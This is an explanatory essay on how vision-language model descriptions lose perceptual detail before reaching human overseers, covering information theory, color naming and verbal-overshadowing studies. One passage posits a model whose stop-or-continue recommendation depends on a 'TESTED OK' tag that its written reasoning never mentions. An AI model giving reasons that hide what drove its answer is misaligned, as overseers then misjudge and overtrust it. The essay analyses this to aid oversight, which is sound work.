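# What Is Lost When AI Systems Put Perceptual Evidence into Words for Human Overseers

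## The path from sensor data to an overseer's decision

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Companies and researchers use these models to watch security cameras, draft radiology reports, index documents and keep records for robots. In many of these uses, a person is still responsible for the outcome but often works from the model's text and rarely looks at the image. The text can be accurate and still omit the one detail the decision depends on. It can also describe something the image does not show, or give reasons for a conclusion other than the ones that produced it.

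The *evidence* is the sensor data that bears on the question, such as an image, video, screenshot or recording. A *report* is any text that a system produces about the evidence, from a one-line caption to a page of reasoning. The *overseer* is the person, or sometimes a second model standing in for a person, who must approve, correct or stop the system.

Suppose a factory has a camera above a metal press. A vision-language model writes one line about each frame, and a supervisor in another room reads the lines as they arrive and decides whether to stop the machine. One line reads "Worker in a yellow helmet feeds a steel sheet into the press", and the supervisor lets the press run. The path to that decision has four stages: the evidence (the frame), the model's internal representation of the frame, the report (the line), and the decision. Each stage depends only on the one before it, unless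 the supervisor opens the frame.

The factory is invented, but a real mine has used a similar system. *MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language model that monitored footage from ten underground cameras for four months. A small detector first searches the video for people and discards every frame without one. The model then takes three frames from each three-second window of the remaining video and picks either one of 35 safety regulations or "no violation". A human confirms every prediction before it enters the record, but only after the detector has discarded frames, so a leak in an empty tunnel would never reach the reviewer.

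### From pixels to a line of text

The frame is a grid of pixels, about 8.3 million at 4K resolution (3,840 by 2,160). It already leaves out part of the scene, since the camera has a fixed angle and a pillar may block the view, but nobody further along the path has a more complete record.

Three components turn this grid into text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes them for the Qwen Team's family of open models. A vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each, a list of numbers reflecting what the patch and its surroundings contain. A merger then compresses every two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into a single vector, called a *visual token*, with the length that the third component expects. That component is a language model of the kind behind text chatbots. It normally receives words, or pieces of words, as vectors called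 embeddings, and the visual tokens are added to the same input sequence. In the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), they enter the input "like the embedding of any other token".

From there the language model does what it does with any text. It computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. If $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $q$ for the instruction and $w_1, \dots, w_T$ for the words of the report, the probability of the whole report is

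$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid v, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid v, q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

The frame enters this formula only through $v$, so any detail lost from $v$ will be missing from the report, barring a lucky guess. Each word also depends on the words before it. After "Worker in a yellow", some continuations are likely whatever the camera recorded.

How much $v$ loses depends on the model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages their vectors in blocks of sixteen to produce 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels on a side. *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide to sending images to its Claude models, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels and a limit on the number of patches. Larger images are scaled down before they are divided. A 4K frame is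 reduced to 2,576 by 1,449 pixels on recent Claude models, about 45 per cent of the original pixel count, and to 1,456 by 819 on older ones, about 14 per cent. Video loses more, because systems like the one in the mine sample a few frames and nothing that happens between them reaches the encoder.

The internal representation consists of vectors, and words come only at the third stage. Two shades of rust can have different vectors even where English has one word for both. Qwen3-VL feeds features from three different depths of the vision encoder into the early layers of the language model, so that the language model receives information about both fine texture and whole objects.

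The text a model produces depends on what it was asked for. A *caption* describes the image in general, an answer responds to a question about it, and a summary may cover a day of video. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For the press, the model might write, "The guard hinges at the top and its lower edge sits above the worker's hands, so the guard is open." The Qwen Team trained "thinking" versions of its models on long examples of this kind. A chain of thought gives a supervisor more information than the answer alone. But the model produces it word by word like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it lists what the answer depended on, so for oversight it is another report from the model.

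Written reasoning is also slow. Wu and colleagues gave it up in the mine because the computation it requires grows with both the length of the text and the number of cameras. They trained their model to output a single rule number instead. The reviewer gets a fast answer that is easy to check against the rulebook, but it can only be one of 36 possible outputs.

### Why people read instead of looking

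The supervisor could watch the video, but there is usually too much of it. Before the mine began using the model, two inspectors shared the ten feeds in shifts that covered eighteen hours a day, so nobody watched for six hours each night. The site has a hundred fixed cameras in all. Even during the covered hours, attention flags, and a person watching ten screens doesn't look at any one of them for long.

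Reading is also quicker. Amazon (2025) introduced text descriptions for its Ring doorbells and home cameras so that customers can tell from a glance at their phones whether an alert is urgent. One example is "Two people are peering into a white car in the driveway." Amazon deliberately keeps the descriptions short and limits them to the main subject that set off the alert and what it is doing, so they leave out another person further back in the shot.

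Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* suggests that owners of its cameras search by typing questions such as "Did something eat my plants?" and read a daily brief, so they don't have to open every clip. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists other areas where captions are now used in place of images, including document processing, company archives and product recommendation.

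Some evidence would not help an overseer who cannot interpret it, even on a large screen. *A Unified Vision-Language Model for PSMA PET/CT Report Generation, Visual Question Answering* (2026) presents a model that writes radiology reports from three-dimensional scans, in which one channel shows where a tracer has gathered and the other shows anatomy. A patient who distrusts the report gains little from opening the scan. The factory supervisor, like anybody, can check whether a guard is open, but would have the same difficulty as the patient with a thermal image or a vibration trace from the same press.

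The next reader is often another program. An inspection system in *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) captions photographs of wind-turbine blades so that its later modules can work on text alone. Text is convenient here because, as the survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) points out, one language model can generally read the notes that another system made from its images. The survey adds that a system can also keep the source images for later checking.

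The loss of detail when images are put into words is plainest in robots. According to *RAVEN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), most current systems caption what the camera records and store the captions, because raw video is too bulky and repetitive to serve as a robot's memory. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that notes several mugs on a counter but not their colours, and is later asked for a particular mug. The note was a *question-blind description*, in which the describer had to choose what to mention before anyone knew what would matter. A programming assistant that has forgotten a detail can reopen the file, but the robot has to go back and look, and someone may have moved the mugs by then.

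The factory lines are also written without knowledge of the question the supervisor will need to answer. This affects first whether the supervisor opens the frame, and then the decision about whether to stop the press. The supervisor will open the frame only if the line gives cause for alarm, so storing all the video does not solve the problem by itself.

### Errors of seeing and errors of saying

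A report may be wrong because the system's internal representation lacks or distorts something the frame shows, which is an *error of seeing*. It may also be wrong because the text omits or misstates something the representation captured, which is an *error of saying*.

Suppose a hairline crack, three pixels wide in a 4K frame, runs across the body of the press. On an older Claude model, downscaling the image narrows the crack to about one pixel, and the encoder then has to represent it as part of a patch of grey steel. The model writes "Press in normal condition." If the crack is missing from the encoder's vectors, telling the model to look more carefully won't recover it, though a close crop from the original frame might.

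Suppose instead that the safety guard is wide open, large and well lit, and the line reads "Worker feeds a steel sheet into the press." The supervisor asks whether the guard is open, and the model, given the same frame, answers that it is. The line omitted the open guard even though the model's representation already contained that information.

A follow-up question can therefore help show which error has occurred, but the test is rough because a model may answer yes to whatever the question suggests. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. It asks whether a picture shows a particular moth, for example, and repeats the question with three wrong names. The model is counted as recognizing the moth only if it answers yes to the right name and no to all three wrong ones. The paper focuses on questions that need outside knowledge, such as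 where the moth lives, so a wrong answer after recognition may come from a missing fact rather than a poor description. It also presents its categories as results of particular tests, not as proof of what caused an error. The same caution applies to the press, where a model that fails the question about the crack may still encode some information about it that the language component cannot use.

A reader who has only the text cannot tell the two errors apart. In November 2025, a 9to5Google reviewer testing Google's camera descriptions at home read that he had loaded a bicycle into the car. The object was a disc golf cart, and he had not loaded it. He also cites a worse case, from The Verge, in which the system described a homeowner's shotgun as a "garden tool". Perhaps the vectors for that object resembled those for a rake, or perhaps they were good enough to identify a gun and the language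 model produced a vaguer noun. The phrase on the phone is the same either way, but the first error calls for a sharper image or a crop, and the second for a different instruction or a direct question.

### Five failures on the path

The *limited capacity of words* affects the step from representation to report. A line of text can hold only a few facts, and some perceptions have no short name, such as the particular way a drive belt sags before it slips. Hu and colleagues describe a "captioning bottleneck" that reduces shape, layout and style to coarse text. A careful human writer at the factory would face the same limit.

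*Disturbance of the describer* runs in the opposite direction, from the report back to whoever wrote it. Psychologists have found that putting a perception into words can impair the describer's later recognition of the thing perceived, an effect they call *verbal overshadowing*. An inspector who writes "slight wobble" about a shaft may later remember the phrase better than the movement. The closest parallel in a model is the process in the formula above, where the words already written become input for the next one.

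A *false addition* is a detail in the report that the evidence does not show, such as a helmet on a bare head. Machine-learning researchers call this hallucination. The error can start in perception, if the model's vectors for dark hair resemble those for a dark helmet, or in wording, if the model writes "helmet" because that word often follows "worker in a".

*Omission* is the reverse, where something relevant is in the evidence but missing from the report. It too can begin at either place, as it did with the crack and the guard. The open guard differs from the sagging belt because "guard open" is only two words and would have fitted in the line. Supervisors are unlikely to notice an omission by reading the text alone, because everything left in the line may be true.

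The last failure is *perception that goes unreported*, in which something in the model's internal representation affects its recommendation but doesn't appear in its text. Suppose the model writes out its reasoning and then ends each line with a recommendation to continue or stop. A tag marked "TESTED OK" hangs on the press. The model recommends "continue" when the tag is in the frame and "stop" when it isn't, yet its written reasoning mentions only the guard and the position of the worker's hands. Researchers check for this by changing such a cue, confirming that the answer changes with it, and then searching the written reasoning for any mention of the cue, which they call *cue acknowledgement*. The supervisor not only lacks a fact about the press, as with an ordinary omission, but also has a mistaken idea of why the model recommended letting it run, and may trust the next recommendation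 because of that mistake.

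## How much a description can carry

Before reading a description of the current frame, the factory supervisor might put the chance of a fault at 2 per cent. A useful description raises or lowers that estimate. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much uncertainty the description removes.

The starting point is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about something, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If $F$ stands for whether the frame shows a fault, its entropy is

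$$H(F) = -\sum_{f} P(f)\log_2 P(f).$$

At a fault rate of 2 per cent this comes to 0.141 bits, well below a coin toss, because anyone who always guesses "no fault" is nearly always right. *Mutual information* is the average drop in entropy when the supervisor learns something else, here the report $R$:

$$I(F;R) = H(F) - H(F \mid R).$$

It is zero if the wording has nothing to do with the fault, and equals $H(F)$ if the wording settles the question.

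### The ceiling on a report

Let $E$ be the evidence and $Z$ the model's internal representation of it. Each stage on the path depends only on the one before, and under that condition the *data-processing inequality* holds:

$$I(F;R) \le I(F;Z) \le I(F;E).$$

A report therefore can't carry more about the fault than the describer's representation held. The proof is short. Someone who has $Z$ learns nothing further about the fault from $R$, because the model wrote $R$ from $Z$. Having both is therefore worth $I(F;Z)$ bits. Someone who reads the report first gets $I(F;R)$ bits, and then whatever the representation still adds, written $I(F;Z \mid R)$. The two totals must agree, so

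$$I(F;R) = I(F;Z) - I(F;Z \mid R),$$

and the last term cannot be negative. That term measures the errors of saying. The errors of seeing are $H(F \mid Z)$, the uncertainty that would remain even with full access to the representation. Together they make up $H(F \mid R)$, all the doubt that the supervisor is left with.

The inequality assumes that the frame is the model's only source of information about this fault. A model that also reads the maintenance log can write a line that contains more information about the fault than the frame does, but then the log is part of the evidence. General knowledge from training doesn't raise the limit. A model may have learned that open guards are dangerous, but that knowledge is the same for every frame, so it can't be used to distinguish one frame from another.

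Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, apply the idea to a vision-language model that first describes an image and then reasons from the description to an answer. They compare the model's uncertainty about each word of the description with and without the image. The larger the difference, the more the word depends on the image. If the difference is small, the model would probably have written the word anyway. They excluded questions that the model could answer without the image. On all six benchmarks, descriptions that depended more on the image led to more correct answers, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.94. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 32 per cent for the group of descriptions that depended least on the image to 80 per cent for the group that depended most.

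Those correlations compare groups, which removes much of the variation between individual descriptions. The inequality also applies only by analogy, as the paper acknowledges, because this model can still use the image while it reasons. It applies strictly to a supervisor who has only the text.

### Bits and decisions

Bits measure uncertainty, but the supervisor cares about what happens to the press. Suppose 2 per cent of frames show a fault. Stopping the press for a check costs 1, in whatever unit the factory uses, and letting it run with a fault costs 100. The model's line mentions a fault in 60 per cent of the frames that have one and in 1 per cent of those that don't. The supervisor knows these rates and always takes the action with the lower expected cost.

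Out of 10,000 frames, 200 show a fault, and the descriptions mention it in 120 of those. Of the 9,800 frames without a fault, 98 have descriptions that wrongly mention one and 9,702 do not. The descriptions are therefore right about whether there is a fault in 120 + 9,702 = 9,822 frames, or 98.2 per cent. A model that wrote "no fault" every time would be right in 98 per cent.

For the information, consider what the supervisor should believe after each kind of line. A mention raises the chance of a fault to 120/218, or 55 per cent, which leaves 0.993 bits of uncertainty. A line without one lowers the chance to 80/9,782, or 0.82 per cent, which leaves 0.0685 bits. Weighted by how often each occurs,

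$$H(F \mid R) = 0.0218 \times 0.993 + 0.9782 \times 0.0685 \approx 0.0886.$$

The report removes 0.1414 − 0.0886 = 0.0528 bits, about 37 per cent of what there was to know.

With no report, never stopping costs 0.02 × 100 = 2 per frame and always stopping costs 1, so the best policy is to stop every time. A supervisor who sees the image stops only for real faults, which reduces the cost to 0.02. A supervisor who reads the report makes 218 stops per 10,000 frames and misses 80 faults, which costs (218 + 8,000)/10,000 = 0.82 per frame. Compared with always stopping, the report reduces the cost by 0.18, about 18 per cent of the 0.98 reduction from seeing the image. Nearly all the remaining cost comes from the 80 faults that the report left out.

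The 37 and the 18 differ because mutual information takes no account of what a mistake costs. If a missed fault cost 10 instead of 100, the same report would carry the same number of bits and recover 55 per cent of the image's value. The wording matters too. Here is the original line beside two invented alternatives, with costs back at 1 and 100:

| Style of line | Real faults mentioned | Sound frames with a false mention | Frames right | Share of information | Cost per frame | Share of image's value |
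|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 1% | 98.2% | 37% | 0.82 | 18% |
| Terser | 50% | 1% | 98.0% | 29% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Cautious | 95% | 20% | 80.3% | 27% | 0.32 | 70% |

The terser line carries some information but is worthless to the supervisor. When it mentions no fault, the chance of one is still 1.02 per cent, and stopping the press is cheaper whenever that chance exceeds 1 per cent. The supervisor would therefore stop the press whether or not the line mentioned a fault. The cautious line is wrong about a fifth of the frames and carries the least information of the three, but it is worth almost four times as much as the original. A developer who chose among them by accuracy would discard the most valuable one.

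All of this is consistent with the inequality, because the cautious line has to come from the frame or from a representation of it. If it could be produced by rewriting the original line, a supervisor with the original could do the same rewriting and would lose nothing. Zhang and colleagues met a related problem in training. Rewarding a model only for descriptions that depended on the image worked significantly worse than also rewarding correct answers, presumably because a description can depend heavily on parts of the image that are irrelevant to the question.

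### Evidence that a reader can use

The cost of 0.02 applies only if the supervisor can recognize a fault by looking. If the image were a thermal one that the supervisor couldn't interpret, looking at it would leave the cost at 1, and the report would be better, at 0.82. Shannon's theory doesn't account for this difference because its ideal reader can carry out any computation, however long.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader's limits into the definition. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that a particular reader can apply. The reader's uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average surprise that any method in the set achieves:

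$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right].$$

*Usable information* is then the improvement over predicting with no input at all, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only methods a person can carry out in a few seconds, the result can be very different. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in a cipher. In Shannon's sense, the scrambled text carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation would recover the plain text from it. But a human reader learns almost nothing from the scrambled text until somebody decrypts it. Pixels are a milder case. Xu and colleagues argue that a neural network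 does something similar to decryption when it turns raw pixels into features from which a simple method can predict a label.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a more careful account, in which processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The inequality applies to Shannon information, which processing still cannot increase. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) distinguishes between the structure in data that an observer with limited computing power can learn and the part that stays unpredictable to that observer, such as the output of a good random-number program.

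The best argument for putting perceptual evidence into words is that it makes the evidence usable, so any comparison between a report and an image has to specify who is looking at the image. But a description can help only with what the describer's representation captured.

A text can also contain all the visual evidence and still be useless to a reader. A program could write out a whole 4K frame as numbers, which at 24 bits per pixel would come to about 199 million bits. People read ordinary English prose at 28 to 45 bits per second, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), so the frame would take at least 51 days to read. The limit on a report is therefore usually what a person can take in and what the shared vocabulary makes easy to express, rather than what text could encode.

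### The speed of words and the speed of the senses

The usual figure for speech is 39 bits per second. Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured it by recording ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a summary from the French national research organization CNRS, describes how the team counted syllables per second, then estimated how many bits each syllable carries from how hard it is to predict from the one before. The languages ranged from 5 to 8 bits per syllable. Speakers of languages with more bits per syllable talk more slowly, so the rate is roughly 39 bits per second in almost every language.

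The estimated rate depends on how much context the listener can use. Zheng and Meister use Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit per character when the reader can use all the preceding text. At a comfortable narration speed of 160 words a minute, that gives 13 bits per second for listening, a third of the earlier figure for speech. Both calculations leave out tone of voice and the speaker's identity, which matter when the evidence is a recording of someone talking.

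The senses deliver far more information per second than speech does. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones of one eye 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this before it reaches the brain, and they put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an older estimate of about 10 million, scaled up from recordings from guinea pigs. By either estimate, one eye could send the brain at least a quarter of a million times as many bits per second as speech conveys.

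Zheng and Meister also make the stronger claim that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces ten characters a second at one bit each. A competitor who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first looks at it for about 5.5 seconds to memorize which of roughly $2^{65}$ arrangements it is in, which comes to 12 bits per second. The estimates they list range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, so 10 is a rough summary of varied results.

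Critics mostly object to what the figure excludes. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Jiang (2026) similarly points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. It leaves out the grip, balance and constant correction by touch needed to turn one face of the cube. Jiang also leaves open whether the brain runs a faster stream of plans that never shows in behaviour.

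The dispute changes little for a person who reads text and makes deliberate decisions, since both sides accept the low figure for that kind of work. It matters more for the direct observation that reading replaced. An operator standing beside the press may step back from an odd movement before being able to describe it.

The gap between eye and speech also exaggerates what a report loses, because the figures for the eye are capacities and most of what passes through has no bearing on any decision. The supervisor's uncertainty about a fault is 0.14 bits per frame. The line "Worker in a yellow helmet feeds a steel sheet into the press" has 60 characters, so by Shannon's estimate it carries about 60 bits, more than 400 times that uncertainty. A short line therefore has ample room for the answer when the describer knows the question, but it runs out of room when the describer doesn't.

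Jiang notes that a few words can convey a great deal when both people share a background, since the words only have to refer to it. "Belt sagging like last Tuesday" is precise to a supervisor who was there last Tuesday. The risk is that their backgrounds differ without anyone noticing. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin". Each person assumed that the others shared their own meaning.

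### Some perceptions have names and others do not

Languages spend their limited vocabulary well, at least for colour. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues tested this in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), using a method called the information bottleneck. Let $M$ be the colour as the speaker has it in mind, $W$ the word and $U$ the colour that the listener has to work out. An efficient vocabulary makes

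$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

as small as possible. The first term is the cost of a complicated vocabulary, the second is how much the listener learns, and $\beta$ sets how much precision is worth. Xie and Alanwar, who use the result to argue that language works as a compressor, report that the colour vocabularies of more than a hundred languages lie near the optimum.

A near-optimal language with a few colour words loses about as little as a vocabulary that simple can lose, but its descriptions can still be far from the original. The optimum also reflects what people ordinarily need to tell each other about colour, so it may not suit an inspector who has to tell two stages of rust apart. Language models may make the loss worse. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that the models' word vectors reproduce human category boundaries but drop finer distinctions that people keep.

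*Codability* is how easily and consistently speakers of a language can name a given kind of perception, and it varies by sense and by language. Asifa Majid and colleagues compared 20 languages across five senses and, according to Xie and Alanwar, found 13 different rankings of which perceptions were easiest to name. In Malay, shape came first and smell last, while in Umpila, an Aboriginal language of Australia, the order was reversed. Smell was the hardest to name in most languages. The limits of the human nose don't explain this, because the Jahai, hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, have about a dozen abstract words for odours and name smells as consistently as they name colours. English speakers usually name the source instead, saying, for example, that something smells like burnt rubber.

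An English report on the press is therefore likely to describe shapes and positions better than the smell of hot insulation or the timbre of a worn bearing, even if the sensors pick up all of them equally well. The Jahai case also suggests that training can help. Maintenance engineers who agree on names for bearing noises can convey more in a line than ordinary vocabulary allows, provided the supervisor has learned the same names.

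### Judging likeness from words alone

Descriptions can also be tested on whether they preserve which things seem alike. *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2022) used six sets of 120 photographs for which people had already rated the similarity of every pair. The researchers recruited 328 people to describe the photographs, collected about 15 descriptions of each, and used a language model to turn the descriptions into vectors. They used a second model to do the same for short labels such as "red onion". They predicted that people would find two photographs more similar the closer the photographs' vectors were. They adjusted the weights of the vectors on some photographs and tested the predictions on others.

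On average, labels and descriptions together explained 66 per cent of the variation in the human ratings, while features from an image-recognition network explained 49 per cent. The figure for labels and descriptions ranged from 44 per cent for fruit to 85 per cent for automobiles. Knowing whether two pictures had the same label alone explained 69 per cent of the variation for automobiles but only 20 per cent for fruit. Perhaps people compare cars by named type and fruit more by appearance, though the experiment didn't test this.

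Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022), in *Words are all you need?*, extended the approach to sound and video with 1,492 new participants. In the video experiment, some people rated how similar the activities in two short clips were, on a scale from 0 to 6. Others tagged the clips in a chain, with each person rating the earlier tags and adding any that seemed missing. Clips ended up with eight or nine tags on average. Similarity between tags correlated with the human ratings at 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the best video-recognition model, which worked from the footage.

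With one well-rated tag per clip, the correlation fell to 0.35. The full set of tags explained about 55 per cent of the variation (the square of the correlation), and the single tag about 12 per cent. Tags from the start of the chain, before later participants had improved on them, reached a correlation of only 0.44. The high correlation therefore came from descriptions that several people had checked and extended. A single line written for an overseer by one describer is closer to the weaker conditions.

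No text method matched the agreement among the human raters, which is the practical ceiling for a test like this. In all three media, combining text with features from the images, sounds or video gave the best predictions. The original media evidently contained information about similarity that the text vectors lacked, although the software that turned the words into vectors may have lost some of it.

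The same paper reports an average correlation of 0.29 for captions of its photographs generated by three automatic systems. Those systems are now long out of date. Xie and Alanwar cite later work in which multimodal language models formed concepts of objects whose dimensions match human similarity judgements. That finding concerns the models' internal representations. A caption can still omit what a model represents, and later tests of caption utility measure this directly.

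These experiments favor descriptions in two ways. The describers were told to describe the activities in the clips, and the raters compared activities, so the describers in effect knew what the raters would compare. Similarity ratings are also not very sensitive to small details. Raters would probably give close to the top rating to two frames of the same press, one with the guard open and one with it shut, so a description that left out the guard would do almost as well on this test as one that included it.

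### Finer than any vocabulary

Some philosophers hold that no vocabulary, however rich, would close the gap completely. Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), distinguished two ways of carrying a fact. The sentence "the cup has coffee in it" carries that fact and nothing more specific about the cup. A photograph cannot carry it without also showing how full the cup is, how dark the coffee looks and what shape the handle has. Dretske called the first form digital and the second analog, and argued that perception delivers information in analog form. On his account, forming a belief converts some of that information to digital form and discards the rest.

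In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans doubted that anyone has as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. In older laboratory work, according to *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*, people identifying single stimuli from a set transmit about 2.5 bits on average, enough to distinguish about six alternatives. The same people can distinguish far more when they see the stimuli side by side. If having a concept requires being able to apply it again on another occasion, then people experience differences for which they have no concept, and a report made of shared concepts will leave those differences out.

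John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that a person has a concept for every visible shade, because anyone looking at a sample can think "that shade". The concept is as fine-grained as the perception, since the sample fixes what it means. Diana Raffman and others objected that people often cannot recognize the exact shade again once the sample is gone, and so may not have a lasting concept of it. McDowell had already allowed that the ability to recognize the shade might be short-lived, and philosophers still disagree about whether such a brief ability counts as a concept.

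Overseers don't need to settle that question, because both sides agree that the phrase works only when the reader can see a sample. If the model writes "the belt has turned that shade of brown", a supervisor with the frame open knows exactly which shade it means, but one with only the text learns just that the belt is brown. Paint manufacturers solved the same problem with printed charts that give each shade a four-digit number, which identifies the exact colour only for someone who has the chart.

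## When describing a perception impairs the describer

The data-processing inequality treats the describer's representation as fixed during description, but describing something may change a person's memory of it. In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (1990), the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who wrote a description of a face were afterwards worse at recognizing it.

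### The robbery film

Participants watched a 44-second film of a staged bank robbery and then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. For the next five minutes, half of them wrote down everything they could remember about the robber's face, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then saw photographs of eight men who fit much the same description, and either picked one as the robber or said he wasn't there.

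Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, report that in one of the 1990 experiments, 64 per cent of the people who had listed capitals picked the robber, compared with 39 per cent of those who had described him, a loss of 25 percentage points. In another, participants wrote the description straight after the film and did the filler task afterwards. The rates were 71 and 49 per cent, a loss of 22 points.

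The finding was odd, because trying to recall something usually strengthens the memory of it. It also mattered to the police, who ask witnesses for a description before showing them a line-up. But later experiments gave mixed results, and a review in 2001 put the average loss at about 12 points. The original samples were also small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 22-point loss ran from less than 1 point to 44.

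In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment on a scale large enough to measure the effect properly. Schooler supplied the film, photographs and instructions, and 31 laboratories registered their plans before collecting any data. Because of a mistake in the shared protocol, participants described the robber straight after the film and then did a 20-minute crossword, whereas in the main 1990 experiment the filler task had come first. After one laboratory noticed the mistake, 22 of the teams ran a second round in the intended order.

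The mistake turned out to be useful. People who described the robber straight after the film were 4.0 percentage points less likely than controls to pick him out (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). No single laboratory's result was clearly different from zero, and in ten of the 31 the describers did better than the controls, so anyone counting successes and failures would have concluded that there was no effect. When people described him 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, they were 16.3 points less likely to pick him out (12.1 to 20.5), and describers did worse than controls in all 22 laboratories.

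Changing the order altered two intervals, as Alogna and colleagues point out. The wait between film and description rose from zero to 20 minutes, and the wait between description and line-up fell from 20 minutes to zero. If the harm depends on the line-up following immediately, it rarely matters in police work, because police seldom hold a line-up minutes after taking a statement. If the harm depends on the delay before describing, it affects most witnesses.

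### Weaker memory or more caution

A more basic objection, raised by Laura Mickes and others, was that every line-up in these experiments contained the robber, so the answer "not present" was always wrong. A person who had become more cautious would score worse even with an intact memory. The replication gave some reason to suspect this, because among people who failed to pick the robber, the describers were more likely than the controls to reject the whole line-up rather than choose the wrong man.

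Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. Each face produces some feeling of familiarity, and the witness makes an identification only if that feeling passes a threshold. When the test is a single photograph, let $H$ be the share of people who identify the robber when they see him, and $F$ the share who identify an innocent man when they see him instead. The ability to tell the two apart is

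$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into units of standard deviation. A stricter threshold lowers $H$ and $F$ together and leaves $d'$ roughly where it was. A weaker memory lowers $d'$.

Wilson and colleagues therefore reran the experiment with nearly 3,900 people and gave about half of them a test without the robber in it. Two of their experiments used line-ups of six, and two used a single photograph, which police call a show-up.

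| Test | Description written | Robber identified, no description | Robber identified, description | Innocent man identified, no description | Innocent man identified, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up | At once | 49% | 52% | 11% | 9% |
| Line-up | After 20 minutes | 62% | 38% | 9% | 7% |
| Single photograph | At once | 65% | 57% | 29% | 18% |
| Single photograph | After 20 minutes | 68% | 43% | 25% | 17% |

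When people gave an immediate description and were then shown a single photograph, correct identifications fell by 8 points, which would have counted as verbal overshadowing in the original design. But mistaken identifications fell by 11 points, and $d'$, which measures the ability to tell guilty from innocent, works out at about 0.9 without a description and 1.1 with one, a difference that could be chance. These people had become more cautious, with no measurable loss of that ability. With a delayed description, $d'$ fell from 1.1 to 0.8, a statistically significant loss. The pattern was the same with line-ups. So part of the classic result is caution, and the rest, at least when the description comes late, is a real loss of the ability to tell guilty from innocent.

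Confidence remained a good guide to accuracy even after a delayed description. People who had given one and were highly confident about the suspect they picked from a line-up were right 91 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they made fewer of these highly confident identifications than the control group did.

### Why words might hurt

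One explanation for the remaining loss is interference, in which people mix up their memory of the words they wrote with their memory of what they saw. Xie and Alanwar recount an old demonstration of a similar effect, in which people who were shown two circles joined by a bar later redrew them as eyeglasses or a dumbbell, depending on which label they had heard.

Wilson and colleagues offer a specific version of this explanation for the robber. After 20 minutes, people used fewer words that set him apart from the other men in the line-up, such as those about his chin or cheeks, but about as many that fitted all of them, such as "white" and "male". Someone who relies on a generic description when choosing will be drawn to the wrong faces. To test how informative the descriptions were, the researchers gave 128 people who had not seen the film one description each and asked them to find the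 robber among the eight photographs. The success rate was 14 per cent with descriptions written immediately and 3 per cent with delayed ones, compared with 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

Those readers were in the same position as an overseer who has only the report. In the replication, people who had seen the film and written a delayed description, which had supposedly impaired their memory, still picked the robber from the same eight photographs 38 per cent of the time. Any harm from writing the description was small compared with what the readers lost by having only the words.

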